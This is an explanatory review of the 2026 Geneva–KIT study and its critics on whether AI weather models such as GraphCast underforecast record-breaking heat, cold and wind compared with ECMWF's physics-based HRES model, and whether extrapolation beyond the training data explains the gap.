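# AI weather models and unprecedented extremes: the Geneva–KIT explanation of 2026 and the evidence for and against it

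## How physics-based and AI models forecast the weather

In April 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a weather model built on the equations of atmospheric motion forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. It attributed the gap to extrapolation, arguing that the AI models learn from the weather of past decades and become unreliable outside that range. In October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that newer AI systems mostly beat the leading physics-based model on temperature records, and contested that explanation.

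### Physics-based forecasts

Meteorologists have forecast the weather by solving equations numerically for over half a century. A forecast's lead time is the interval between its start and the moment it is for. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate that useful lead time has grown by roughly one day per decade.

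Physics-based forecasting, also called numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. Each cell has a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The model calculates how fast each of these values is changing from the values in the surrounding cells, using Newton's laws for a moving fluid and the conservation of mass, energy and water. It applies those rates to move the forecast forward by a few minutes, recalculates them from the new values, and repeats the process well over a thousand times for a ten-day forecast. The grid is too coarse to represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thunderstorm, so modellers use approximate formulas instead. A physics-based model therefore relies partly on approximation, and it has biases of its own. But as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, its equations are the same above a historical record as below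 it.

Before any of this can run, the model needs a value in every cell, and nobody measures the atmosphere in every cell. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose model serves as the usual yardstick in this field, fills the gaps by data assimilation. Its method, 4D-Var, combines observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short-range forecast, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). One cell is enough to show the principle. Suppose the last forecast put it at 30 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 33 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. The best combination leans towards the more accurate of the two:

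$$x_a = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_f) = 30 + \frac{4}{5}\times 3 = 32.4$$

Here $x_f$ is the forecast, $y$ the observation, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ their typical errors. 4D-Var does something similar for all cells at once over a window of several hours, and uses the model's equations to spread information from well-observed places to poorly observed ones. Meteorologists call the resulting starting state an analysis.

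ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has produced both deterministic and probabilistic forecasts. The deterministic forecast, HRES (for "high resolution"), is a single run from the analysis on a grid of about 0.1°, or 9 km. It gives one value for each place and time. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until two runs that began almost alike show different weather. The IFS ensemble therefore runs about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, which together give a probabilistic forecast, a distribution instead of a single value. If 10 of the 50 put London above 38 °C on Tuesday, the forecast probability of that is 20%.

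HRES therefore shows one possible state of the weather, including sharp fronts and hot spots, while averaging the ensemble blurs these features into a pattern that no single day would have. In 2020 and 2022, the years at the centre of the dispute, the ensemble also ran on a coarser grid than HRES. ECMWF has since refined the ensemble's grid.

### ERA5 and HRES-fc0

To score a forecast, researchers need a record of the actual weather across the whole globe, on the same grid as the forecast. No network of instruments provides one, so they use analyses.

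The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, which ECMWF produced by assimilating decades of observations with one fixed version of its model. Fixing the version matters for counting records, because a jump in ERA5 then can't come from a model upgrade, though it can still come from a new satellite. The grid spacing is 0.25°, about 30 km. Zhang and colleagues explain that ERA5's estimates for midnight and noon UTC use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for an HRES analysis. An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 therefore has a small advantage that no real forecaster could have, and they say HRES overcame this disadvantage in their comparison. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *RealBench* that existing benchmarks rely mostly on such delayed reanalyses.

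HRES-fc0 is the hour-zero field of an HRES forecast, the state from which the model starts. Its finer grid follows mountains and coastlines more closely than ERA5's does. It also draws on more and newer observations and, by 2022, came from a much more recent version of the model, as Wessel and colleagues note. But HRES-fc0 has no historical archive comparable to ERA5's, so researchers take the old records from ERA5 even when they check the forecasts against HRES-fc0.

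Each value in the two datasets combines measurements with a short physics-based forecast, like the 32.4 °C above, so it is not a direct observation. It also represents a whole grid cell, and a thermometer in a valley town inside that cell can easily read several degrees higher. The two datasets differ enough that the choice between them can change which model forecasts records more accurately.

### One AI forecast, step by step

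An AI weather model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It contains none of the equations used in physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai.

Take a GraphCast forecast that starts at midnight. The input is the state of the atmosphere at midnight and at six o'clock the evening before, on a 0.25° grid of 1,038,240 points, each with its temperature, wind, humidity and so on at the surface and at a series of heights. The network returns the change in each of these numbers over the next six hours. Adding the changes to the midnight state gives the forecast for 6 a.m. That forecast then goes back in as if it were an analysis, and out comes noon. Twelve passes make a three-day forecast. Beucler, Neelin and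 colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, $f_\theta$ the network with its parameters $\theta$, and the hat marks a forecast. After $n$ steps the lead time is $n\Delta t$. Any mistake in the first step becomes part of the input to the second, which is why developers often train a model on several steps in a row, and why some prefer longer steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for 6 and 24 hours, so it can reach day three in three passes. The whole calculation takes minutes on a single graphics processor, where a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

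The network's parameters are learned from ERA5. In training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and forecasts the state six hours later. The computer compares this forecast with the ERA5 state for that time and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times with other dates. Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the version of GraphCast used for the 2018 forecasts in the April study trained on the years 1979–2017. The version of GraphCast used for the 2020 forecasts had data up to 2019. At one state every six hours, 1979–2017 provides about 57,000 states of the global atmosphere, but these cover only 39 summers.

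Developers choose how to measure a model's error. The standard choice is the squared error, $(\hat{x}-x)^2$, averaged over places, variables and times, so that one miss of 4 °C counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 °C. Not every model uses it, and Messori and colleagues mention absolute error as the other common option. The choice is central to the dispute. Beucler and colleagues explain that the single forecast that minimises squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given what is known when the forecast starts. For absolute error, it is the median. An average of possible heatwaves is milder than the worst of them, and the October critics base much of their case on this.

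AI models also depend on physics-based ones. They mostly use ERA5 and IFS analyses for both training and forecasting, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, it had to upgrade the ensemble version of its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on the same day, because it had found that the old version did worse when it started from the new IFS's analyses. A prototype at ECMWF now forecasts directly from observations, without using analyses in training or as a starting point.

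### Root mean square error and bias

Most of the scores in this field are versions of two simple quantities. Suppose a model forecasts the noon temperature at one place on four days:

| Day | Forecast (°C) | Observed (°C) | Error (°C) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 30 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 32 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 35 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 39 | −3 | 9 |

The bias is the average of the errors, −4/4 = −1 °C, so the forecasts are one degree too cool on average. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, √(12/4) ≈ 1.7 °C. It measures the typical size of an error, regardless of direction. The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors around it (here 3 = 1 + 2). Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to ask how much of a model's error on records is bias and how much is scatter.

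On day 4 alone, the hottest day, the RMSE is 3 °C and the bias is −3 °C. A score over a full year and the whole globe includes very few days this extreme, so large errors on them barely worsen a model's score. Global scores also weight each cell by its area, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2*, the public archive that supplied most of the forecasts in the dispute, ranks models in its headline tables by global RMSE relative to HRES.

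### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

AI models have better average scores than physics-based models. In 2023, GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, where a target is roughly one variable at one height and one lead time. In 2025, GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Messori and colleagues cite both figures in their November 2026 review and conclude that AI models match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores.

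Those two counts come from the models' developers. ECMWF's figures are perhaps more informative, because the centre builds both kinds of model and runs them side by side. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that in 2025 AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS for most variables, both at the surface and higher up. For precipitation, the improvement was equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. The report also found that AIFS made fewer large errors in temperature near the ground, especially on still winter days. AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than the IFS did, but it made the storms too weak.

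Gavin (2026) is more cautious in *AI and climate modeling update*, a November post on the climate-science blog RealClimate, writing that the AI forecasts do well and are "sometimes better" on some short-term measures. That seems too reserved for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, given the numbers above. Gavin worries mainly about what such models do when someone changes the climate they run in, for example by warming the whole ocean at once.

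AI models are also in daily use. ECMWF began issuing the single AIFS forecast operationally on 25 February 2025 and added a 51-member AIFS ensemble on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on measures that included surface temperature. Google launched WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026 and put it into Search, Gemini and Maps (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). The model produces a set of 64 forecasts every hour, reaching 15 days ahead, according to Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*.

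The move from single forecasts to ensembles matters more for this dispute than any of the percentages. Many of the newer AI systems take a random input along with the state of the atmosphere and are trained to produce a realistic spread of outcomes, so each run gives one possible future rather than an average. All the AI models in the April study were of the earlier, deterministic kind. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who took no part in the study, called them an "older generation" in Tandon's (2026) Carbon Brief article, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Physics-based forecasting has also changed. On 12 May 2026, thirteen days after the study came out, ECMWF (2026) announced that it had dropped HRES as a separate forecast because HRES now duplicated the ensemble's control run (the member with an unaltered starting state). The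 same day, the centre stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

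## What the Geneva–KIT study measured and how it explains the result

Before the April study, most tests of AI models on extreme weather looked at one event at a time, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues listed several in a conference talk in May 2026. AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones well but their intensity poorly, as AIFS did at ECMWF. They forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year. Studies with larger samples often used a threshold such as the 95th percentile of the test data, which mostly includes moderate extremes.

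Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva and two colleagues wanted a large sample of unprecedented weather. From two full years, they selected every temperature and wind speed over land that broke the 1979–2017 record for the same place and month.

### How the benchmark defines a record

The old record for a grid cell $s$ in a calendar month $m$ is the highest value in ERA5 for that cell and month:

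$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \in T,\ t \in m} x_{s,t}$$

Here $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature two metres above the ground at time $t$, and $T$ is the set of times 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC on each day from 1979 to 2017. Cold records use the minimum instead of the maximum. Wind records use the highest wind speed ten metres above the ground.

The cells that Zhang and colleagues plot include one at 37.5° N, 121° W, in California's Central Valley, where they mark several record-breaking values in August 2020. The 39 Augusts from 1979 to 2017 provide 39 × 31 × 4 = 4,836 temperatures for this cell, and the highest is the old record. Suppose it is 40.0 °C (the temperatures in this example are invented). If ERA5 has 41.5 °C at five in the afternoon on 15 August 2020, that is a heat record with an exceedance of 1.5 °C. A cooler reading of 41.0 °C the next afternoon is also a record, because Zhang and colleagues never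 update the old one. A forecast of 39.8 °C for the first afternoon has an error of −1.7 °C and misses the record, while a forecast of 40.3 °C correctly predicts a record despite an error of −1.2 °C.

The study keeps the old records fixed because nobody retrains the AI models during the test, so a record in 2018 can't improve a forecast in 2020. This reasoning holds for Pangu-Weather and FuXi, but less well for the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts, because its training data ran to 2019. Some of the values counted as records in 2020 may be lower than values from 2018 or 2019 that it trained on.

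The test years are 2018 and 2020 because the WeatherBench 2 archive has GraphCast forecasts only for those two (and FuXi forecasts only for 2020). The study covers 244,450 land cells, each checked at 00 and 12 UTC, and leaves out Antarctica because some of the AI models behaved oddly there. That makes about 179 million combinations of cell and time in 2020, including 162,751 heat records (about one in every 1,100), 32,991 cold records (about one in every 5,400) and 53,345 wind records. The heat records include some set during the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the US heatwave of that August.

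These numbers are much larger than the number of separate weather events. A heatwave that breaks records in 500 grid cells on four afternoons produces 2,000 records. The two checking times also limit where heat records can appear. The old record is the maximum over all four times of day, so in practice a new value can beat it only where 00 or 12 UTC falls in the warm part of the local day. In California, 00 UTC is late afternoon. In much of South America and Australia, both times fall in the morning or evening, which probably explains why the study found few or no records there. When the study also checked 06 and 18 UTC, it found more records in both regions and in Southeast Asia, and HRES still outperformed the AI models.

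### Larger errors on records, mostly in one direction

Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They defend this as the standard way to avoid an unfair comparison, since each model is scored against the dataset it starts from. But the main result therefore compares errors measured against two different estimates of the weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against the same dataset on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature records depended on which dataset they chose, while HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either dataset.

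Over all land cells in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time up to ten days. The scales of the published plots roughly indicate the size of the errors. Over ten days, temperature errors for all cases stay under about 4 °C, while the scales for heat and cold records run to 8 °C and 10 °C. For wind, the scale runs to 1.8 m/s for all cases and 7 m/s for records.

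HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. This counts against chaos as the only cause of the gap, because possible outcomes have usually not spread very far apart two days ahead. However, a mismatch between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 would also be clearest at short lead times, when forecast errors are still small.

Over the whole of 2020, every model had only a small bias. During record-breaking events, the AI models underestimated temperatures in heat, overestimated them in cold, and underestimated wind speeds. HRES's errors were more evenly split between the two directions. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the previous record, mainly because the bias grew. The authors write that the models behave as if their forecasts had "an implicit (soft) cap at a certain local value".

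It helps to work out what a hard cap would look like. Suppose a model could never forecast a value above the old record $r$. If the observed temperature is $r + e$, where $e$ is the exceedance, then

$$\hat{x} - x \le r - (r + e) = -e$$

and the bias would be at least as large as the exceedance. The AI models did better than this on heat. For records that beat the old one by 6 °C or more, their plotted bias at two days is within about 5 °C, so the average forecast for these cases was still above the old record. The models can therefore forecast local temperatures higher than any in their 1979–2017 data, but they don't go far enough. For cold and wind the bias scales run to 10 °C and 12 m/s, and there the average forecast for the largest records may well have fallen short of the old record too.

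HRES was much less sensitive to the size of the record. Its error on cold records barely changed with exceedance, and it only mildly underestimated the larger heat and wind records. The August 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat as well, so the published version is slightly less favorable to HRES.

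The Geneva–KIT study emphasizes how consistent the AI models' bias is. It appears in the tropics and at high latitudes, in every season and in both test years, although heat records have different physical causes in different places. This consistency is good evidence against a local cause, such as one badly represented region. But it doesn't show whether the bias comes from extrapolation or from something else the three AI models share, such as training that rewards a forecast of the average. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show a bias that grows with the size of the record, because of how the cases were picked.

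### Precision and recall

A warning service also needs to know whether a model forecasts a record at all. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a yes-or-no question for each cell and time, and use two standard measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{records forecast that occurred}}{\text{all records forecast}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{records forecast that occurred}}{\text{all records that occurred}}$$

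Suppose 100 heat records occur and a model forecasts 60, of which 45 actually occur. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/100, or 45%. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed records. A model can raise its recall by forecasting records more readily, but this lowers its precision, so neither number is very useful alone.

The AI models forecast too few records, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about as many records as HRES-fc0 contains, though it forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

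A forecaster who knows that a model runs cool can correct a low count of predicted records by adding a degree or two. The Geneva–KIT study therefore shifted each model's forecasts by a multiple of their standard deviation for that grid cell and month, from −1.5 to +1.5, and recalculated precision and recall after each shift to give a curve for each model. If GraphCast's only fault had been a steady cool bias, its curve would have caught up with HRES's. It stayed below HRES's for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, and so did the curves for Pangu-Weather and FuXi. GraphCast's developers had earlier found that it beat HRES on more moderate extremes. This reversal between moderate extremes and records would be expected if the extrapolation argument is right, and it's one of the more persuasive findings in the study, though this comparison also uses ERA5 for one side and HRES-fc0 for the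 other.

The authors also calculated the correlation between forecast and observed records, coding each cell and time as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. The preprint prints the values for two-day forecasts in 2020:

| Pair | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES and HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast and ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather and ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi and ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
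| AI models with one another | 0.60–0.64 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.34–0.40 |

For events this rare, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. HRES forecast roughly the right number of heat records, so its precision and recall must both have been near 60%. GraphCast's correlation of 0.24 for wind records means its precision times recall was only about 0.06. Even if half of the wind records it forecast had occurred, it would have forecast only about one in nine of the records that did occur.

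The AI models' forecasts match each other more closely than they match the observed weather. For heat records, the correlation between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is 0.61. If their errors were independent, it would be about 0.25, the product of their correlations with the observed records (0.51 × 0.49). So they tend to miss the same records and raise the same false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the same biases from their shared training data. That is plausible, but the similarity could also arise because all three models start their forecasts from the same ERA5 states, or because good estimates of the same average would be close to each other.

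### Robustness checks

The authors repeated the comparison in several ways, and HRES came out ahead each time. Some of these checks changed which values count as records:

| Records in 2020 | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 against the monthly record | 162,751 | 32,991 | 53,345 |
| ERA5 against a 31-day window | 90,471 | 18,054 | not given |
| HRES-fc0 against the monthly ERA5 record | 170,136 | 109,155 | 338,235 |

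The 31-day window avoids a problem with calendar months. Monthly records compare a hot 31 May in the northern hemisphere only with other days in May, although 1 June is usually a little warmer. The window compares 31 May with all days from 16 May to 15 June. This removes nearly half of the heat records, and about 70% of the records that meet the new definition also break the monthly record.

Another check kept only the largest exceedance per month at each cell, so that a week-long heatwave counts once per cell. The same heatwave still counts separately in neighbouring cells. The study's 95% confidence bands are therefore probably too narrow, because their width depends on the number of records, which is far larger than the effective number of independent cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between neighbouring cells and leave it to future research.

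The check with HRES-fc0 matters more because it compares all the models against the same reference data. It used the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and HRES again had smaller errors on records. But the old records still came from ERA5, and the number of wind records rose more than sixfold, from 53,345 to 338,235, possibly because of HRES-fc0's finer grid. Most of the added "records" must be places where HRES-fc0 exceeded a threshold taken from ERA5, rather than weather that was unprecedented in ERA5.

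Zhang and colleagues state that GraphCast's developers fine-tuned (further trained) its operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. This should have improved its forecasts, so it is more striking that HRES still outperformed it. But the result is much weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the model had already trained on the 2020 records. If it still underestimated them, something other than the novelty of the values must have contributed.

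The last check addresses the forecaster's dilemma, which is that scoring forecasts only where an extreme occurred rewards models that forecast extremes too often. To avoid this, the researchers selected cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, on a much smaller set of cases. But this selection excludes every case where GraphCast failed to forecast a record, and those failures are a large part of the complaint against AI models. The check therefore compares how well the models forecast intensity when both predict a record, but not how often they miss one.

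These results cover temperature and wind. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University also noted this omission in Tandon's article. The team also did not check the forecasts against weather stations. They expect the result to hold in years after 2020, since AI models tend to perform worse the further the test year is from the training years.

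### The extrapolation argument

The authors explain their result with an argument that runs through the paper and their public statements. It has five premises:

1. The AI models learn only from past weather, as reconstructed in ERA5.
2. Records lie outside the range of that past weather.
3. Neural networks do not reliably predict beyond the range of their training data.
4. The equations in a physics-based model have no such limit.
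5. A warming climate keeps producing new records, some of them by wide margins.

It follows that AI models will keep failing on record-breaking weather, which is where people need forecasts most.

On the first premise, Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models they tested "essentially interpolate between observed historical weather patterns". This does distinguish them from HRES, but the patterns come from ERA5, so the networks still learn from weather that obeys the equations fairly closely.

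The benchmark makes the second premise true by definition, but only in a local sense. A value counts as outside the training data if it goes beyond the 1979–2017 range for its variable, cell and month. The paper describes this as a strong definition, but each AI model trains on the whole globe at once, and a temperature of 41.5 °C in California would not be unusual in the Sahara. The paper is also ambiguous about whether the cap is local. The results section places it at "a certain local value", while the discussion places it around the most extreme observation in the training data, which need not be local.

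The authors support the premise about neural networks by citing failures in image classification, protein research and language models. In their May talk they also showed an example from Shen and Meinshausen, in which several small networks fit their training data almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behave in an "uncontrollable and arbitrary" way outside that range. This example doesn't quite match the weather results, because arbitrary behaviour should give forecasts that are sometimes much too hot and sometimes much too cool, whereas the AI models' errors on records went mostly one way. Explaining a cap requires a more specific premise, such as that networks tend to pull unusual values back towards familiar ones.

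HRES provides the evidence for the premise about physical equations. The University of Geneva press release *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* quotes Zhang as saying that physics-based models "can theoretically represent unprecedented situations". "Theoretically" is an apt qualification because HRES is itself partly approximate and somewhat underestimated the larger heat and wind records.

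The study measures how well the models forecast record-breaking events. It doesn't test the suspected causes experimentally, for example by training the same network with and without a set of extremes. The paper's wording on causes is fairly cautious. It says the difference between learned patterns and physical equations "likely explains" the gap, and that the AI errors are "at least partly" due to limits on extrapolation. But elsewhere it calls the one-sided bias "strong evidence" for a structural problem. The Geneva press release drops most of the hedges. In it, Zhang calls the difficulty of generalising beyond the training data "the main problem with AI models" and says it leaves them with something like "an implicit ceiling".

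Zhang also gave Tandon a somewhat different reason, that developers built many of these models for general weather conditions and that forecasting extremes is a "secondary task". The problem would then lie in what the training rewards, which developers could change without adding new extremes to the training data. This is closer to the critics' explanation.

### The prediction about probabilistic models

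Zhang and colleagues accept that the deterministic models they tested smooth out sharp features because they are trained to predict an average. But they extend their conclusion to the newer AI ensembles, writing that these "likely face similar extrapolation challenges" on record-breaking events because they also train on ERA5.

The preprint introduced this prediction with the words "as our results suggest", although none of the results came from a probabilistic model. The published version drops that phrase and relies on the shared training data instead. This is an improvement because it makes clear that the prediction is inferred from the premises. The prediction also makes the argument testable. An ensemble trained on the same data should have the same limit if the limit comes from the data, but should largely avoid it if the limit comes from forecasting an average.

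The team did not all sound equally confident about whether probabilistic models would do better. Engelke told Tandon that these models are more likely to capture record-breaking extremes and that it was important to evaluate them. In the May talk, the team said that evaluation was ongoing. A month later, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that they still suspected the newer models would have similar limitations. Wessel and colleagues published their own test of such models in October.

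### The advice on warnings

The study's practical advice is more cautious than the theory behind it. In KIT's press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang says that for high-risk applications "one should not rely solely on AI". According to the release, if a model systematically underestimates extremes, warnings may come too late or not at all. The researchers want forecasting centres to keep funding and running physics-based models alongside AI models, and to test both on the most damaging kinds of weather.

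Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich and co-author of the study, told Tandon that the result was "not unexpected" and called it a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models "too quickly". He expects AI models to keep improving. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne, who was not involved in the study, thought it justified keeping physics-based models in operation "in spite of their tremendous computational costs".

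This advice doesn't depend on the extrapolation argument being right. A forecaster in 2026 who had only GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi would have had good reason to want a physics-based forecast as well, whatever made the three models underestimate records. But if the cause was that models can't extrapolate beyond their training data, the newer ensembles need the same backup, and developers have to find a way to train models on extremes that have never happened. If the cause was that the three models each produced a single average forecast, the newer ensembles may already avoid much of the problem. Engelke told Dumé that he hoped other researchers would use the benchmark as a protocol for testing the next generations of AI models.

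## What counts as outside the training data

The extrapolation argument depends on records being outside the weather that the AI models trained on. Zhang and colleagues define records so that this is true for one variable, at one grid cell, in one calendar month. But the argument works only if records are also new in a way that would make a neural network fail, and a record can be new in some senses but not others.

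### Range, hull and distribution

Suppose the August training data for the same California cell contain just three kinds of weather: calm nights (15 °C, wind 1 m/s), cool windy days (20 °C, 12 m/s) and hot still afternoons (40 °C, 2 m/s). These numbers are invented.

The simplest way to test whether a new state is outside these data is to check each variable against its range. A state is outside if its temperature is below 15 °C or above 40 °C, or if its wind speed is below 1 m/s or above 12 m/s. On a graph of temperature against wind speed, these limits form a rectangle.

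A second test uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$H = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

On the graph, the hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points, which here is a triangle. Machine-learning researchers often use "interpolation" to mean prediction inside the hull and "extrapolation" to mean prediction outside it.

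The remaining test is probability. A state is outside the training distribution if the process that produced the training data would hardly ever produce it, wherever it lies on the graph. The three tests can disagree:

| New state | Outside a range? | Outside the hull? | Improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C, 10 m/s | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40.3 °C, 2 m/s | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| 28 °C, 7 m/s | No | No | Yes |

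The hot, windy day in the top row breaks no record, but it is outside the hull. Its temperature plus twice its wind speed is 56. The same sum for the three training points is 17, 44 and 44, so no weighted average of them can exceed 44. The afternoon at 40.3 °C does break a record, although nobody would find it surprising after an afternoon at 40 °C. Even in an unchanging climate, a later August could exceed the highest value from 39 earlier ones. The last state is inside the triangle, but in a gap with no training data.

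Real weather can also be new only in how its variables combine. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that before Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024, the northward transport of moisture was unprecedented for the area, even though neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented on its own.

The Geneva–KIT study defines extrapolation in terms close to the probability test, as prediction from an input "far away from the distribution of the training predictors", but its benchmark checks the range. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using the range instead of the hull. A hull is impractical to compute in many dimensions because the number of its faces grows so quickly with dimension. The range is also the stricter test, because the hull always fits inside the rectangle formed by the ranges, so any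 point outside the rectangle is outside the hull. They also mention a paper that makes the hull nearly useless for this purpose, since almost any new data point would fall outside it.

### Almost everything is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new data point almost never lies inside the hull of the training set. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of training points $N$ is above the following threshold, and almost certainly outside if $N$ is below it:

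$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. Intuitively, this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. The outer 1% of the radius contains 2% of the area of a disc, but 63% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, with few training points beyond them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

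Images and weather maps are not evenly spread through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, then kept a random few of these. With 10 numbers per image, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and to 0–1% for two collections of photographs. The digit collection and one of the photograph collections each had 50,000 training images, close to the 57,000 atmospheric states in ERA5 for 1979–2017. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features.

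*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when the data have more dimensions than there are training points, a new point will almost never be in the convex hull of the training data, because $N$ points span at most $N-1$ dimensions and the new point would have to fall exactly within that flat slice of the space. GraphCast's grid has 1,038,240 temperatures near the ground alone, and the model was trained on 57,000 states. So by the hull test, GraphCast extrapolates in practically every forecast, including the ordinary ones on which it beats HRES.

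Being outside the hull therefore can't be what separates records from ordinary weather. The claim that AI models "essentially interpolate" between past weather patterns is also hard to defend, unless "interpolate" means something looser, such as staying close to familiar states. Novelty can still matter, because a point can be just outside the hull or far from it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), test images from one photograph collection lay outside by about 27% of the hull's diameter, which limited how far the classifier could go wrong.

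The range test has a similar problem when applied to the whole input. Zhang and colleagues call a point out-of-distribution if at least one variable is beyond its training range. They counted 249,087 heat, cold and wind records over land in 732 global states from 2020, an average of about 340 per state. Records cluster, so some states had far fewer, but including the oceans and the upper air would add more. Hardly any state in 2020 can have stayed within the training range everywhere. The benchmark therefore works as a test of novelty only if the novelty that matters is local.

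### Local records and global training data

It is doubtful whether a local record counts as outside the training data for a network that trains on the whole globe. Only the hottest deserts could set a heat record above every temperature in ERA5. When records are defined by calendar month, a warm spell in February might set a record of −5 °C at a cell in Siberia where −5 °C is unremarkable in April. Wessel and colleagues also separate records by hour of the day, so a warm night can set a record at a temperature that the same place reaches every afternoon.

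Messori and colleagues describe records in their review as values outside the range a model has trained on, but add that a value unprecedented at one location may not be unprecedented in a global model's training data. Cold records are perhaps the clearest example. The AI models trained on data that included Antarctica, which the benchmark leaves out, so almost every cold record in the test must have been milder than an Antarctic winter night. The models still forecast these records too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. If the models have a cap, it would have to depend on the place, the season or the wider weather pattern, because they can produce lower temperatures elsewhere.

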